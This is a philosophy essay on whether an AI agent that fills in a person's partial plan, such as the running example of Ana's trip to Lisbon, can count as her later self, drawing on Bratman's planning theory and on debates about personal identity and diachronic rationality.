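# Can an AI agent complete a person's partial plan the way the person's later self would?

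## Partial plans and the question of who completes them

The planning theory of intention describes how people organise their conduct over time by deciding some matters early and leaving the rest for later. In its founding text, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which leave some matters open. Someone must eventually decide those matters, and in the examples Bratman uses to explain the theory, the planner does so a few hours or days later.

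People can now hand this work to an AI agent, a system that chooses and takes steps towards a goal someone has given it. Today these systems are usually built on language models. The principal is the person whose plan it is at the start and who asks the agent to carry it further. When the agent fills in what the principal left open, does it take over the role the principal's later self would have had, or does the result remain another agent's plan, carried out for the principal? Philosophers have written a great deal about plans and about acting for others, but very little about AI agents in these terms. The theory that follows is Bratman's. Most of what it implies for AI agents comes from others' extensions of his work or is inferred from it.

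### Why people plan ahead, and why they stop short

Many philosophers had explained intention through desire and belief. On their view, when a woman raises her arm to signal for a cab, her intention is just the right connection between her desire to signal, her belief that raising her arm will do it, and the movement. Bratman's 1992 article *Planning and the Stability of Intention* nicknamed this a "glue theory" and started instead with intentions about the future. For example, Bratman intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday, and the question is what that intention does between now and then.

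His answer is that the intention commits him. He can wish to fly on Sunday and also wish to stay another day, but an intention to fly settles the question, so his later thought and action can build on it. When Sunday comes, the intention will normally control what he does, and until then he reasons on the assumption that he is going.

Bratman asks why people should plan ahead instead of making each decision when it comes up. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and attention, and people often have little of either when they need to act, so deciding early lets them think carefully about actions they would otherwise rush. People also need to coordinate, with others and with themselves. Bratman's wife, for example, can plan to meet his plane only if he has settled on a flight. Millgram's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection of the same name,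 illustrates the saving in effort with a student, Timna, who plans to study for the next two hours. She need not think about films, the gym or a spare shift at the restaurant, because the plan has ruled them out.

The same limits explain why plans stay partial. Working out every detail in advance would use up the resources that planning is meant to save, and much of the relevant information does not exist yet. A fully detailed plan would also fail at the first surprise. So people settle the outline first and fill in the rest in stages.

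### Problems of means and the filter on options

A partial plan raises questions for further reasoning and determines which options are relevant to answering them. In Bratman's example, once he has settled on a Sunday flight, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. In his terms, the plan *poses a problem of means*. Taking a cab is a relevant option because it would help solve that problem, whereas reading a novel would not.

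The afternoon limousine would also get him there, but he has already planned to see an old friend that afternoon. His existing plans therefore act as a *filter of admissibility*, excluding options that conflict with them. He could still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between these remaining options.

The plan to see the friend rules out the limousine before the person compares the options on price and comfort, even if the limousine is the cheapest and most pleasant ride in the city. Bratman says that intentions supply "framework reasons", which shape what it is rational to decide. The force of these reasons ultimately depends on how well the whole practice of planning serves what people rationally want. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built this narrowing of options into a design for a computer reasoner with limited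 resources.

### The norms on plans

For plans to do these jobs, the person who holds them has to meet standards of consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) regards these as demands of rationality.

Consistency requires a person's plans, taken together, to fit with one another and with the person's beliefs. Someone can plan a Sunday flight or a Sunday wedding in another city, but it would be irrational to plan both. Sub-plans mesh when they can all be carried out together.

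Means-end coherence requires a person to fill in a plan with sub-plans about means and preliminary steps. Bratman requires these sub-plans to be at least as extensive as the person believes the plan *now* requires, so the demand depends on the time. A person with a Sunday flight can reasonably have no idea on Thursday how they will reach the airport. If they still have no idea an hour before the plane leaves, they fail to meet the demand unless they give up the flight.

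Stability is the hardest of the three to state, because plans must resist change without becoming immovable. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present beliefs, which suggests that the intention no longer holds once those beliefs change. Bratman thinks this comparison is misleading. Suppose someone has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. The play is still affordable, so they don't have to reconsider, as they would if they came to believe they couldn't attend. But they now have less reason to go. Reopening the decision takes time, and other plans may by now depend on it. Sometimes the person would change their mind on reflection, but the benefit would be too small to justify the time and disruption. In those cases, Bratman argues, it can be reasonable to see the play, even though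 someone choosing from scratch at the door would reasonably choose the concert.

People can't calculate every time whether a decision is worth reconsidering. Bratman therefore evaluates the habits that govern when people reconsider. He holds that leaving a decision alone is reasonable when it comes from habits that serve the person well enough in the long run. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, thinks the norm of stability needs a companion norm, "plasticity", which applies mainly where people drop a plan without reconsidering it.

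Other philosophers doubt that these are norms of rationality at all, or think they are really norms on belief. Bratman has also worried that his own defence of them is too weak. If the reason to plan is that it usually saves effort, that doesn't explain why someone should stick to a plan on the one occasion when breaking it would clearly do better. His later answer is that people who meet the norms meet some of the conditions for governing their own lives, both at a given moment and over time, and that they care about governing their own lives. Millgram is sceptical because a great many people let others run their lives, and a battalion commander acting on orders who fails to plan coherently seems to go wrong in the same way as a self-directed person. If he is right, a plan can satisfy every norm while serving someone else's ends, so the fact that a completed plan meets the norms is no evidence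 of whose plan it is.

### Whether a planner has to fill in the plan

Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (*Analysis*), argues that we need at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, a norm to fill in the details of one's coarse-grained or partial plans. Diachronic norms connect what a person thinks at one time with what the same person thinks at another. Snedegar is responding to Brian Hedden's book *Reasons Without Persons*, which argues that a theory of rationality needs only synchronic norms, meaning norms on a person's state of mind at a single moment. Snedegar also explores how someone might account for the same requirement using only synchronic norms.

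Suppose a man plans to repaint his kitchen some day, with no deadline, and leaves the colour, the paint and the date open. In January he has decided nothing further, which is fine, since nothing is due. The same is true every month for ten years. No single month looks irrational, yet something has plainly gone wrong with him as a planner. A norm that applies over time can identify the fault as his continued failure to settle the details. A defender of the single-moment view might appeal to Bratman's version of means-end coherence, which requires a plan at any moment to be as detailed as the person believes it needs to be by then. This works well for a flight on Sunday, but less well for the kitchen, because the man may never believe that the details are needed yet. Hedden (2017) responded in the same symposium, in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman*, and the norm remains in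 dispute.

Even if Snedegar is right, his norm leaves open who has to complete the plan. Most people can fulfill a duty to complete a tax return by having an accountant do it, and perhaps they can delegate a partial plan in the same way. But if the norm connects one person's earlier and later *reasoning*, handing the reasoning to someone else might count as escaping the norm.

### Ana's week in Lisbon

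In March, Ana decides to spend a week in Lisbon in October to see her brother and attend a conference, and she sets a budget. She leaves the flights, lodging and evening plans undecided.

Her plan already serves both functions by giving her problems to solve (which flight to take, where to sleep) and ruling out some solutions, such as a flight that lands after the conference has ended or a hotel that would use up the whole budget in two nights. Several flights remain, and she can choose between them by weighing price against a convenient departure time.

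In version A, Ana fills in the rest of the plan herself in September. She picks flights, takes a room in a guesthouse in the old town rather than the conference hotel, and keeps two evenings for her brother. Each decision is a refinement, meaning that it fills in something the partial plan left open. The Ana who makes these decisions is the later self of the Ana who planned in March.

In version B, an AI agent makes the refinements in September, working from Ana's instructions and her records. It produces the same itinerary, with the same flights, guesthouse and two evenings. The completer, meaning whoever or whatever makes the refinements, is Ana in version A and the agent in version B.

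The itineraries match by stipulation, so any remaining difference between the versions has to lie in who did the choosing and how. Real AI agents may well choose the wrong guesthouse, which is a good reason to be careful with them, but the stipulation sets aside such concerns about quality. Three questions about version B are easy to confuse.

The AI agent searched for flights, compared them and booked. But people routinely credit an act to someone who took no part in carrying it out. For example, when a lawyer signs the papers for a house on a client's behalf, the client has bought the house. This is proxy action, where one party's act counts as another's. It usually depends on authorisation, which is the principal's permission for someone else to act on their behalf within limits. Ana gave the agent instructions, so there is at least a case that she booked the flights.

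From March onwards Ana intended to sleep somewhere in Lisbon that she could afford, but she did not yet intend to sleep in that particular guesthouse. In version A she forms that intention in September, when she chooses the guesthouse. In version B it is less clear that anyone has it, at least until Ana reads the itinerary and takes the choice over as her own, which this report calls adoption. Whether the agent can have an intention about guesthouses is a separate question.

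Whether the itinerary is Ana's plan or the agent's may depend on the level of the plan. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes a student who keeps her overall plan of earning a law degree but changes a sub-plan, switching from criminal law to tort law. His example involves only one person, but the same layering suggests that in version B the week in Lisbon could be Ana's plan down to the budget and the agent's plan below that. It could also be Ana's plan at every level.

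Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Millgram's commander acts for himself and forms his own detailed intentions, but he serves an objective that somebody else chose. Legal writers have begun to apply Bratman's theory to a related problem, liability for harm involving AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that it is difficult to prove what a human intended when the instructions to an agent were vague, and argues that Bratman's account of plans as commitments that rule out alternatives and guide further intentions offers a more workable basis. This application is the paper's, not Bratman's, and liability is a separate question from whether the finished plan is the principal's own.

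### Two answers

One answer is that only Ana can complete the plan as Ana's. Bratman gives the example of someone who decides in advance how to handle questions at an evening interview, sketches part of the approach, and fills in the rest when the interview comes. The intention that guides the person in the evening is the earlier one, kept and updated. Bratman accepts the commonsense view that there is "one agent who acts at different times", and contrasts this with several agents acting together. Someone who applies this to version B will say that Ana in September continues her own plan, while the AI agent works from a description of it. On this view, her September decisions have agential authority, the standing to speak for her, and the AI agent's decisions lack it however well they match hers. The itinerary in version B is a plan that something else made for Ana, and at best she can adopt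 it.

The opposite answer is that anything able to do the later self's work can fill the later self's role. In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden argues that, for evaluating rationality, the relationship between one person at two times is not importantly different from that between two people. Someone who extends this thesis to version B will say that being Ana gives Ana in September no special claim to finish the plan. It matters only whether the completer solves the problems the plan posed, stays within the filter, makes refinements that mesh, and leaves settled matters alone unless there is good reason to reopen them. By stipulation, the AI agent has reached the itinerary Ana would have reached, and if it did so by doing that work, the plan is as much hers in version B as in version A. But Hedden's thesis is about rationality, so a defender of this answer still has to show how it supports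 a claim about whose plan it is.

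## What lets a person's later decisions speak for that person

To judge whether the Lisbon itinerary is Ana's plan in version B, we first need to know what makes it hers in version A. Even in version A, Ana has many thoughts and desires that nobody would take as her view of the trip. One evening in September, tired after work, she wants to cancel the whole thing. An hour later she wants a hotel with a rooftop pool that would use up her budget by Tuesday. She still has the plan she made in March, a long-standing policy of not borrowing for holidays, and a wish to see her brother. All of these attitudes are hers in that she has them, but only some seem to show where she stands. Philosophers say that those attitudes "speak for" her.

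The problem of agential authority is to say which of a person's attitudes speak for that person and what gives them that standing. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, treats it as a problem about attribution, asking what must be true for an action to belong to the person and not to some force at work inside them.

### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a decision represents a person depends on the desires that person has about their own desires. An addict can want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. For Frankfurt, self-control means acting on the second desire, so an addict who gives in to the craving acts against the desire that represents him.

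In 1975 Gary Watson replied that a desire about a desire is still a desire. To add one to a conflict, he wrote, "is just to increase the number of contenders". Its higher level doesn't explain why it should count as the addict's own view. According to a review of *Structures of Agency*, Bratman's 2007 essay collection, this is a central objection that Bratman set out to meet, and he thinks Watson was right about hierarchies made only of desires.

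Bratman asks "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands", a phrase he takes from Frankfurt. To answer, he looks for attitudes whose ordinary functioning amounts to the person directing what they do. He rules out any appeal to a "little person in the head", because saying that the addict himself steps in and takes sides leaves unexplained how this inner addict decides.

### Plans and policies that hold a life together

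Bratman (2000), in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, begins from three features of adult human beings: they reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as agents who persist over time and who start, develop and finish projects. He wants a theory that explains how these features are related and how they can be part of the ordinary order of causes and events.

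Bratman's account draws on theories of personal identity that go back to John Locke. These theories hold that psychological ties, such as memory, make someone later the same person as someone earlier. Plans create such ties too. Ana's plan in March is about what she will do in October, and in October she boards the plane to carry out that plan. Unlike her craving for a rooftop pool, her plans help make her a single person across those seven months. Bratman concludes that when her plans control her conduct, Ana controls it.

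Desires can last as long as plans, though. Ana may have loved the sea for thirty years. According to the review of *Structures of Agency*, Bratman responds by distinguishing continuity from connectedness. Ana's love of the sea can be continuous without referring to any other time in her life. But when she remembers her first day at school, she remembers it as something that happened to her, and when she intends to fly in October, she intends that she, the same Ana, will do it. Mental states whose role requires this reference across time connect the different times in a person's life, and Bratman thinks that connection matters more than how long a state lasts.

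Ferrero's *Introduction to Part 7* (2022), which opens the part on time in a handbook of the philosophy of agency, gives a further reason to require more than continuity. A person can change gradually over many years until almost nothing of their earlier outlook remains. Although continuity is never broken, the later person may have no interest in finishing what the earlier one began, and the earlier one might have to manipulate them into it.

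People sometimes form intentions against their own better judgement and feel alienated from what they then do, and such intentions don't speak for them. So Bratman gives the central role to *self-governing policies*, which are general policies about how much weight to give different considerations when deliberating. A person might have a policy of giving no weight to a desire for revenge, however strong it gets. Ana's policy might be to give an evening with her brother more weight than any conference dinner.

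Policies like these matter a great deal for partial plans because they can settle choices the plan leaves open. Suppose Ana's plan narrows the flights to four. Choosing one means weighing forty euros against two hours' sleep, and nothing she decided in March covers that. Her policies about weights can guide the choice, and they need not follow her beliefs about what is best overall. The review describes a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children exceeds that of their own child, but who still values their own child's welfare more. For Bratman, valuing it more means having a policy of giving it more weight. The reviewer doubts that he has shown such a policy to be rational, given what the parent believes. But if Bratman is right, an agent completing Ana's plan could know everything about which guesthouses are good and still not know which one fits her way of weighing things.

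The reviewer also complains that the account relies on a Lockean theory of identity, which Bratman says little about. Someone who thinks Ana remains the same person because she remains the same living animal will want another reason to let her plans speak for her.

Bratman offers sufficient conditions for a decision to speak for a person. Hinchman notes that Bratman gave up trying to state necessary ones, and the review describes him as open to other structures playing a similar role. So if an AI agent's refinements fail to meet Bratman's conditions, that alone doesn't show that they can't speak for the principal.

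### Governing oneself at a moment and over time

In the 2017 essay with the law student example, Bratman asks what it takes for a person who makes plans to govern her life over time. He starts with a single moment, at which a person governs herself if her practical standpoint guides her choice, the choice fits the standpoint, and the standpoint is coherent enough to settle where she stands. Stone (2019), reviewing Bratman's 2018 collection, explains why coherence matters. If a person intends incompatible things and ignores her earlier plans, there is no more reason to identify her with one of her actions than with another.

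Self-governance over time requires self-governance at the relevant moments along the way. Bratman's example of someone who lacks it is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without going to them. This worked, but while the sirens sang, the ropes controlled what he did, so he was not governing himself then. Bratman considers this successful self-management but not self-governance.

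An AI agent can bind a person as the ropes bound Ulysses. Suppose Ana tells the agent in March to book everything in September and to ignore whatever she writes to it in the meantime. She will probably get to Lisbon, but she will have done it by managing her September self. If the agent instead acts on her September messages, the comparison with Ulysses fails, even if the bookings are the same. Bratman does not extend his example to AI agents, but the extension follows closely from it.

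Self-governance at each moment is still not enough. A person could govern herself on Monday and again on Tuesday while nothing connected the two days. Bratman proposes that the missing connections are the ones involved in planned activity. Her plans settle questions, refer back and forward to one another, raise problems about means and limit the acceptable solutions, and her sub-plans fit together as she fills them in. He calls this the *plan-theoretic model*. Ferrero's contrast between two ways of acting over time helps show what it demands. Someone can make a heap of stones by picking up whichever stone is nearest, without thinking about the result, but someone building a house has to take each step with the whole structure in mind.

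The connections can hold at one level of a plan and break at another, as with the law student who switches from criminal law to tort law. The effect on her self-governance depends on why she switched. If new information gave her conclusive reason to change, keeping to criminal law would have been stubbornness, which Bratman does not count as self-governance. If she could just as well have continued with criminal law while governing herself at each moment, the switch reduces her self-governance over time, though the higher-level plan still supports that self-governance.

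Unlike the student, who replaces a sub-plan she already had, Ana had no sub-plan about lodging. Bratman says in a note that an intention that persists will normally be filled in with further sub-plans over time, so when Ana chooses the guesthouse in September, she carries on the intention she formed in March. When the AI agent chooses the guesthouse, it doesn't go against any earlier intention of hers about lodging. But the plan-theoretic model connects a person's own intentions with one another, and until Ana adopts the agent's choice, she may have no intention about lodging for the model to connect with her March intention.

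### The argument from what plans are for

Bratman first considers an argument for the plan-theoretic model that begins with the function of intentions. It has two premises:

Part of the function of intentions and plans is to settle practical questions in a way that helps keep planned activity connected over time.

(ii) The connections in a planning agent's self-governance over time involve the person's plans performing their function over time.

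From these he draws the conclusion:

(iii) The connections in a planning agent's self-governance over time involve those found in planned activity.

Premise (ii) adapts a remark about personal identity by Sydney Shoemaker, who described psychological continuity as "just the playing out over time of the functional natures" of a person's mental states. Bratman makes a similar claim about plans and self-governance.

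Bratman thinks the argument is inconclusive, because one could describe the function in premise (i) more modestly and say that plans support these connections only while the person still judges that the considerations strongly favour the plan. Sartre's young man, after choosing to stay with his mother over joining the Free French, thinks the considerations favour his plan only weakly. On the modest description, his plan no longer has this function, and he would violate no norm by switching.

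This doubt affects refinements because many of the questions people leave open turn out to be close calls. Suppose Ana finds two guesthouses about equally good and picks the one on the hill in April. If premise (i) is right, she has closed the question and can build on her choice, for instance by choosing restaurants nearby. If the modest description is right, she can switch in May and back again in June without losing any self-governance, provided she doesn't mind the bother. If a slightly cheaper room came up in May, an AI agent that had taken over the plan would have to follow one description or the other in deciding whether to switch.

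Bratman then supports the plan-theoretic model with a different argument, based on a partial resemblance between one person acting over time and several people acting together.

### Willpower and looking back

A person's earlier decision can conflict with what she thinks when the time comes. In another of Bratman's examples, someone resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party. She knows that at the party she will think drinking more is a good idea, and that she will regret it later if she does. She acts against her evaluation at the time if she stops at one glass, but breaks the connection with her morning resolution if she drinks more. Neither looks like clear self-governance over time, yet willpower is supposed to be a central case of it.

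Bratman proposes that she also cares, for its own sake, about governing her own life over time. If she cares about this enough, her standpoint at the party comes to favour one glass, and stopping there no longer goes against it. Other ends can outweigh this one, so her standpoint won't always favour sticking to her plan. Bratman presents the proposal as an inference to the best explanation. He also thinks self-governance is plausibly worth wanting, whereas it would be hard to see why anyone should care about mere tidiness in their attitudes.

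The end he describes is the person's *own* self-governance. A principal with that end may care who fills in her plan as well as how well they do it. Ana might want to choose the restaurant where she and her brother have dinner but not mind who picks the flight. Her standpoint then bears on which choices she delegates, even before the agent makes any.

A further condition comes from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you ill for a day or two, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Bratman argues that willpower doesn't require you to drink the toxin, because you would later regret it, whereas after the party you won't regret having stopped at one glass. He argues that plans commonly extend to such later reflection, at a point he calls *plan's end*. So Ana's trip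 involves Ana in March, in September, and in November, when she may look back on the guesthouse and wonder why she chose it.

### Hinchman's alternative

Hinchman agrees that looking ahead to later regret explains why nobody can form the intention in Kavka's puzzle, but he disagrees about what the regret concerns and why it matters. He thinks an intention rests on self-trust. When people act on an earlier decision without reconsidering the reasons, they trust the self who made it. The regret that matters is regret at having trusted that self, which he calls "trust-regret". Someone who booked a week at a guesthouse and then had a storm may be disappointed with the week but have no reason to regret trusting the self who booked it. Hinchman adds that trust-regret should be fair, so people should not blame their earlier selves for missing something they could not have foreseen.

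In his first argument against Bratman, Hinchman imagines that you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents. You love them now and intend to spend a last week with them, though you fully expect to regret that week for the rest of your life. You can form this intention, but a view that forbids intentions you expect to regret implies that you can't. Hinchman concludes that the later perspective has to be one you *project*, as part of making sense of what you are doing now, even when you don't expect to occupy it. Bratman still refers to anticipated regret in his 2017 essay, so the case is a difficulty for that version of his view too, unless "relevant" regret excludes regret produced by the cult.

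The second argument is that an intention can be stable without having agential authority. Hinchman describes an addict who has resolved to give up drugs but plans a trip to his dealer. On the doorstep he is frightened of the dealer, as he always is, and feels like running away. Even if his deep conflict about drugs means that the purchase isn't fully attributable to him, his plan still exerts rational pressure, because if he gave in to the fear he would fail to carry out a plan he hasn't abandoned. Hinchman concludes that stability depends on the person *claiming* the action as theirs, as the addict does, and not on the action really being attributable to them.

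Hinchman's argument is weaker than it looks as an objection to Bratman's account of self-governance. Hinchman assumes for the sake of argument that deep conflict undermines attribution, but says in a note that he isn't sure it does. Bratman can also accept that the addict has a stable plan and deny that the addict governs himself by it. The two philosophers would then be explaining different things.

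Still, Hinchman's distinction between having authority and claiming it is useful when someone else has refined the plan. In version A, Ana claims the guesthouse as her choice when she settles on it, and answers to herself for it in November. In version B, she may make that claim only when she accepts the itinerary, and if she has regrets later, they may be about trusting the agent's decision. Hinchman also doubts that a theory of self-governance over time needs to start from personal identity. He thinks it needs to explain how the person's *claim* to a settled identity makes an extended action a single piece of self-governance.

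### What the later self does

Bratman gives authority to plans and policies, and treats filling in the details as something that normally happens while an intention persists. He doesn't discuss these refinements as part of his account of authority, and he doesn't list the later self's tasks. The four-part list below is a reconstruction from his account and related work, meant to define the role clearly enough to compare an AI agent against it.

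When Ana chooses in September, she can draw on her whole standpoint, including ends and policies she never wrote down and may never have put into words. An AI agent with years of her email might know a lot about these. But Bratman requires that the standpoint *guide* the choice, and knowing about Ana's standpoint is not obviously the same as being guided by it in the way she is.

The later self can also settle open questions by starting to rely on an answer. Ana settles where to stay when, for example, she tells her brother to meet her at a particular guesthouse. If she has booked a room but still compares guesthouses every night, the question is still open for her. An AI agent that only recommends guesthouses leaves the question for Ana to settle. One that books a room and then plans the evenings around it has at least done something similar to settling it.

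Third, the later self can revise the plan or drop it. The law student uses this power when she changes her field, and the ropes take a comparable power from Ulysses. Ana can move the trip if her brother is away in October, or cancel it. An AI agent can affect the later self's position even if it never decides whether to revise the plan. Bratman notes that early steps in a plan, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, often create new reasons to continue, which he calls a *snowball effect*. If the agent buys that ticket, Ana gains a reason to go from a purchase she may not have seen. Ferrero thinks that in the clearest cases of unified activity, people continue because the original reasons still convince them, not because their earlier steps have limited their options. By that standard, an agent that buys refundable tickets preserves more of the later self's role.

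The last part of the role is continuity with the person who planned. Ana's intention in September to go to Lisbon is the one she formed in March, retained and now more detailed. Ferrero suggests that the functions plans serve for people may be partly independent, and the parts of this role may be too. A human assistant could know Ana's preferences well and have her permission to settle the bookings, or even to cancel the trip, but permission alone would not make the assistant's intention a continuation of Ana's.

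## Whether the one who completes the plan must be the same person

Continuity with the person who made the plan looks harder for a stand-in to supply than anything else a later self brings. The strongest argument against AI completers starts from the fact that the AI agent isn't the one who decided in March to go to Lisbon.

### The argument from sameness of agent

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

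(1) A later self's refinements need no further warrant, because the later self is the same agent who made the plan.

(2) An AI agent is not that agent.

(3) So an AI agent's refinements lack that standing.

A warrant is whatever else must be true, such as permission or later approval, for a refinement to count as part of the person's own plan. It makes sense to ask who authorised the agent to pick a guesthouse for Ana's trip, but not who authorised Ana to pick one herself. The philosophers whose work supports premise (1) were writing about human beings, and the argument against AI agents applies their work to a new case.

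As it stands, the argument shows at most that an AI agent lacks the standing that comes from being Ana. A Portuguese citizen can enter Portugal without a visa because she is a citizen, but a Brazilian on a short visit can too, because a different rule exempts her. Similarly, the agent could get equally good standing from another source. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to claim both that sameness of agent is enough to make a refinement the person's own and that nothing else is enough, and both claims have problems.

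### Lunch at Taco Hut

The best support for premise (1) comes from Nefsky and Tenenbaum's *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. In their example, you look at a restaurant's menu over breakfast and decide to have an avocado burrito for lunch. At noon you walk over and order it. Philosophers have found this puzzling. If you simply do at noon what you decided at breakfast, your earlier self seems to be giving orders to an automaton. But if you eat the burrito only if you judge afresh that you should, you can never really decide anything in advance.

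Several philosophers answer that an earlier decision must put some rational pressure on the later self. David Velleman thinks the decision must give her a reason to follow it. Sarah Paul thinks that dropping it, even for an equally good restaurant, gives her evidence that her decisions don't control what she does, and so weakens an ability she needs when she faces temptation. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that you would then be eating the burrito you decided on partly to protect your powers of decision, although you chose it because it would be delicious. Control can also be harmful even when it works through someone's reasons. A robber who demands your money or your life gives you an excellent reason to hand over your wallet. Nefsky and Tenenbaum also imagine someone who scatters dirty laundry around the house of a neighbour who is determined to clean it thoroughly, then blocks the doors so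 she can't get rid of it. Rationally, she must now wash the clothes or give up her cleaning plan, and the person who scattered them has plainly manipulated her.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum themselves think there was never a puzzle. You decided on the burrito and you are ordering it, so nobody else is controlling you. If a person does something because they intended to, they act autonomously (leaving aside a few odd cases), whether a second or four hours pass in between. The puzzle depends on two incompatible pictures. Deciding at breakfast what to eat at noon requires a single agent who lasts from breakfast to noon, but being controlled by your earlier self requires two agents. Nefsky and Tenenbaum assume only that the person at noon is normally the same as the person at breakfast, and they commit to no theory of what makes this so.

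They also list the ways someone else can settle a question for you, and this part of their argument bears on AI agents. Another person can convince you, offer you an incentive you can't resist, force you, or cause the outcome in some other way. None of these is the same as forming your own intention to act on later. When the AI agent books the guesthouse, it changes Ana's situation because she now has a reservation in her name and a charge on her card. That may well settle where she sleeps, much as a friend's surprise booking would, except that she asked for this one.

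Nefsky and Tenenbaum discuss following through on a decision that is already complete, so applying their answer to filling in a partial plan goes beyond what they argue. Suppose that at breakfast you formed the intention to eat at Taco Hut but left the dish open. At noon you act on that intention by going to the counter, where you choose the burrito. You formed the intention and made the choice, and nobody interfered with either. So far, their answer works as well for filling in a plan as for following one.

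But suppose you forget the plan you made at breakfast, run into Taco Hut at noon to get out of the rain, and order the burrito. You made the plan and chose the lunch yourself, but you haven't completed the plan, only done something that happens to fit it.

### When being the same person isn't enough

Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe a similar case. Someone in a park sees a group practising Tai Chi and decides to sign up for classes. A moment later a stray baseball knocks them unconscious, and they wake with no intention to sign up and no memory of the decision. If they later remember deciding, but not why, and sign up on that basis alone, they are treating the decision as something like expert advice. Nefsky and Tenenbaum regard this as unusual, because normally the intention persists and the person acts on it.

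The exception matters more for plans that people leave unfinished for months. Suppose Ana forgets the Lisbon trip entirely and in September finds a note in her handwriting with the dates, the budget and her brother's address. If she books flights from the note, she is working from a description of a plan, as an AI agent would. She can decide on the spot to go, and then the plan is hers again. Until she does, her bookings have no special connection with what she intended in March, even though she wrote the note. Premise (1) therefore depends on the intention persisting, and being the same person matters because intentions usually persist within one person.

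A person can also remember a plan perfectly and lose the outlook behind it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man asking as "his corrupted later self". His ideals do fade, and when he inherits the land he asks for her consent. She believes that the man she made the promise to no longer exists and so cannot release her from it. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), a short retelling, presents the case as a question of whether a promise attaches to a person or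 to a self.

The Russian's plan left nothing open, but we can change the case slightly so that it involves refinements. Suppose he settles only that the land will go to the peasants, and leaves his older self to decide which families get which fields, and when. The older man gives away the marshes first, puts off the good fields for fifty years and charges rent in the meantime. Each decision is compatible with the plan as the young man worded it, and the man deciding is the same person who made the plan. If premise (1) is right, these decisions need no further warrant, yet his wife would be right to think he is defeating the plan.

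The older man has a right to give up the plan, and he could do so openly, because the land is his and people don't have to keep every plan they made at twenty. But that right doesn't make handing over the marshes a way of completing what the young man began. If he had asked his wife to divide up the estate, she would probably have come closer to the plan than he did, although the choices would still have been hers. Ana could do something similar to what the older man did. If she has quarrelled with her brother by September, and the March plan requires only "an evening" with him, she can pick an evening when he has to work.

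Parfit uses the case to make his reductionist view of personal identity appealing. On that view, a person's existence just consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that living in Parfit's world might be far harder than he allows. One possible difficulty is that, if people ceased to exist when their ideals did, Ana's airline might have to ask whether the woman changing the ticket was the woman who bought it.

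Ferrero's *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (2022) avoids this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of identity over time. The young Russian and the old one are a single *continuous* agent, which is enough for the law to hold the old man to the young man's debts. They are not a single *integrated* agent, because that also requires a commitment to holding their life together from a shared standpoint, which they lack.

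Unlike continuity, integration can be partial. Ferrero also imagines a Russian whose politics drift slowly. In middle age he is a moderate who still endorses some of his youthful projects and sees his present views as a development of the old ones. He expects to keep only some of his current outlook in old age. The moderate therefore shares part of his standpoint with the youth and part with the old man, who may share nothing with each other. At fifty, he could fill in some parts of the land reform as a continuation of his own plan, but he would have to treat the rest as somebody else's. Premise (1) is plausible only if "same agent" means an integrated agent, because continuity alone would count the man with the marshes as the same agent.

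### Whether sameness is needed at all

Hedden would object that the argument gives sameness of person too much importance. He rejects norms that hold over time, and he also defends *Impartiality*, the principle that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role in determining what you ought to think as your beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

Hedden contrasts a physicist, Fickle Frank, with a conference in Frankfurt. Frank changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day without learning anything new. At the conference, a dozen camps of physicists defend a dozen interpretations. Frank looks irrational and the conference doesn't. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence, rather than because Frank is one person and they are many. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they too ought to agree.

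One of Hedden's main arguments uses an imaginary teletransporter, which scans and destroys a traveller's body in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether one duplicate, both, or neither is the traveller. Hedden argues that we can know what each duplicate ought to believe, given her evidence, without settling that disagreement.

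Hedden does not discuss partial plans here, but we can use his duplicating machine to test whether the person who completes one must be the person who made it. Suppose Ana steps into the machine in August with her trip half planned. Each duplicate arrives intending to go to Lisbon, remembering the budget and looking forward to seeing her brother. One of them picks a guesthouse. It would be very odd if we had to settle whether she is Ana before we could tell whether she had filled in her own plan. If that's right, strict identity isn't necessary for completing a plan.

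But the duplicate is a poor model for an AI agent. She has all of Ana's ends and policies as attitudes that move her, whereas an AI agent with access to Ana's email has evidence about those attitudes. The machine case supports the claim that someone other than Ana could complete her plan if that person were internally just like Ana, which is much weaker than the claim that any competent completer could.

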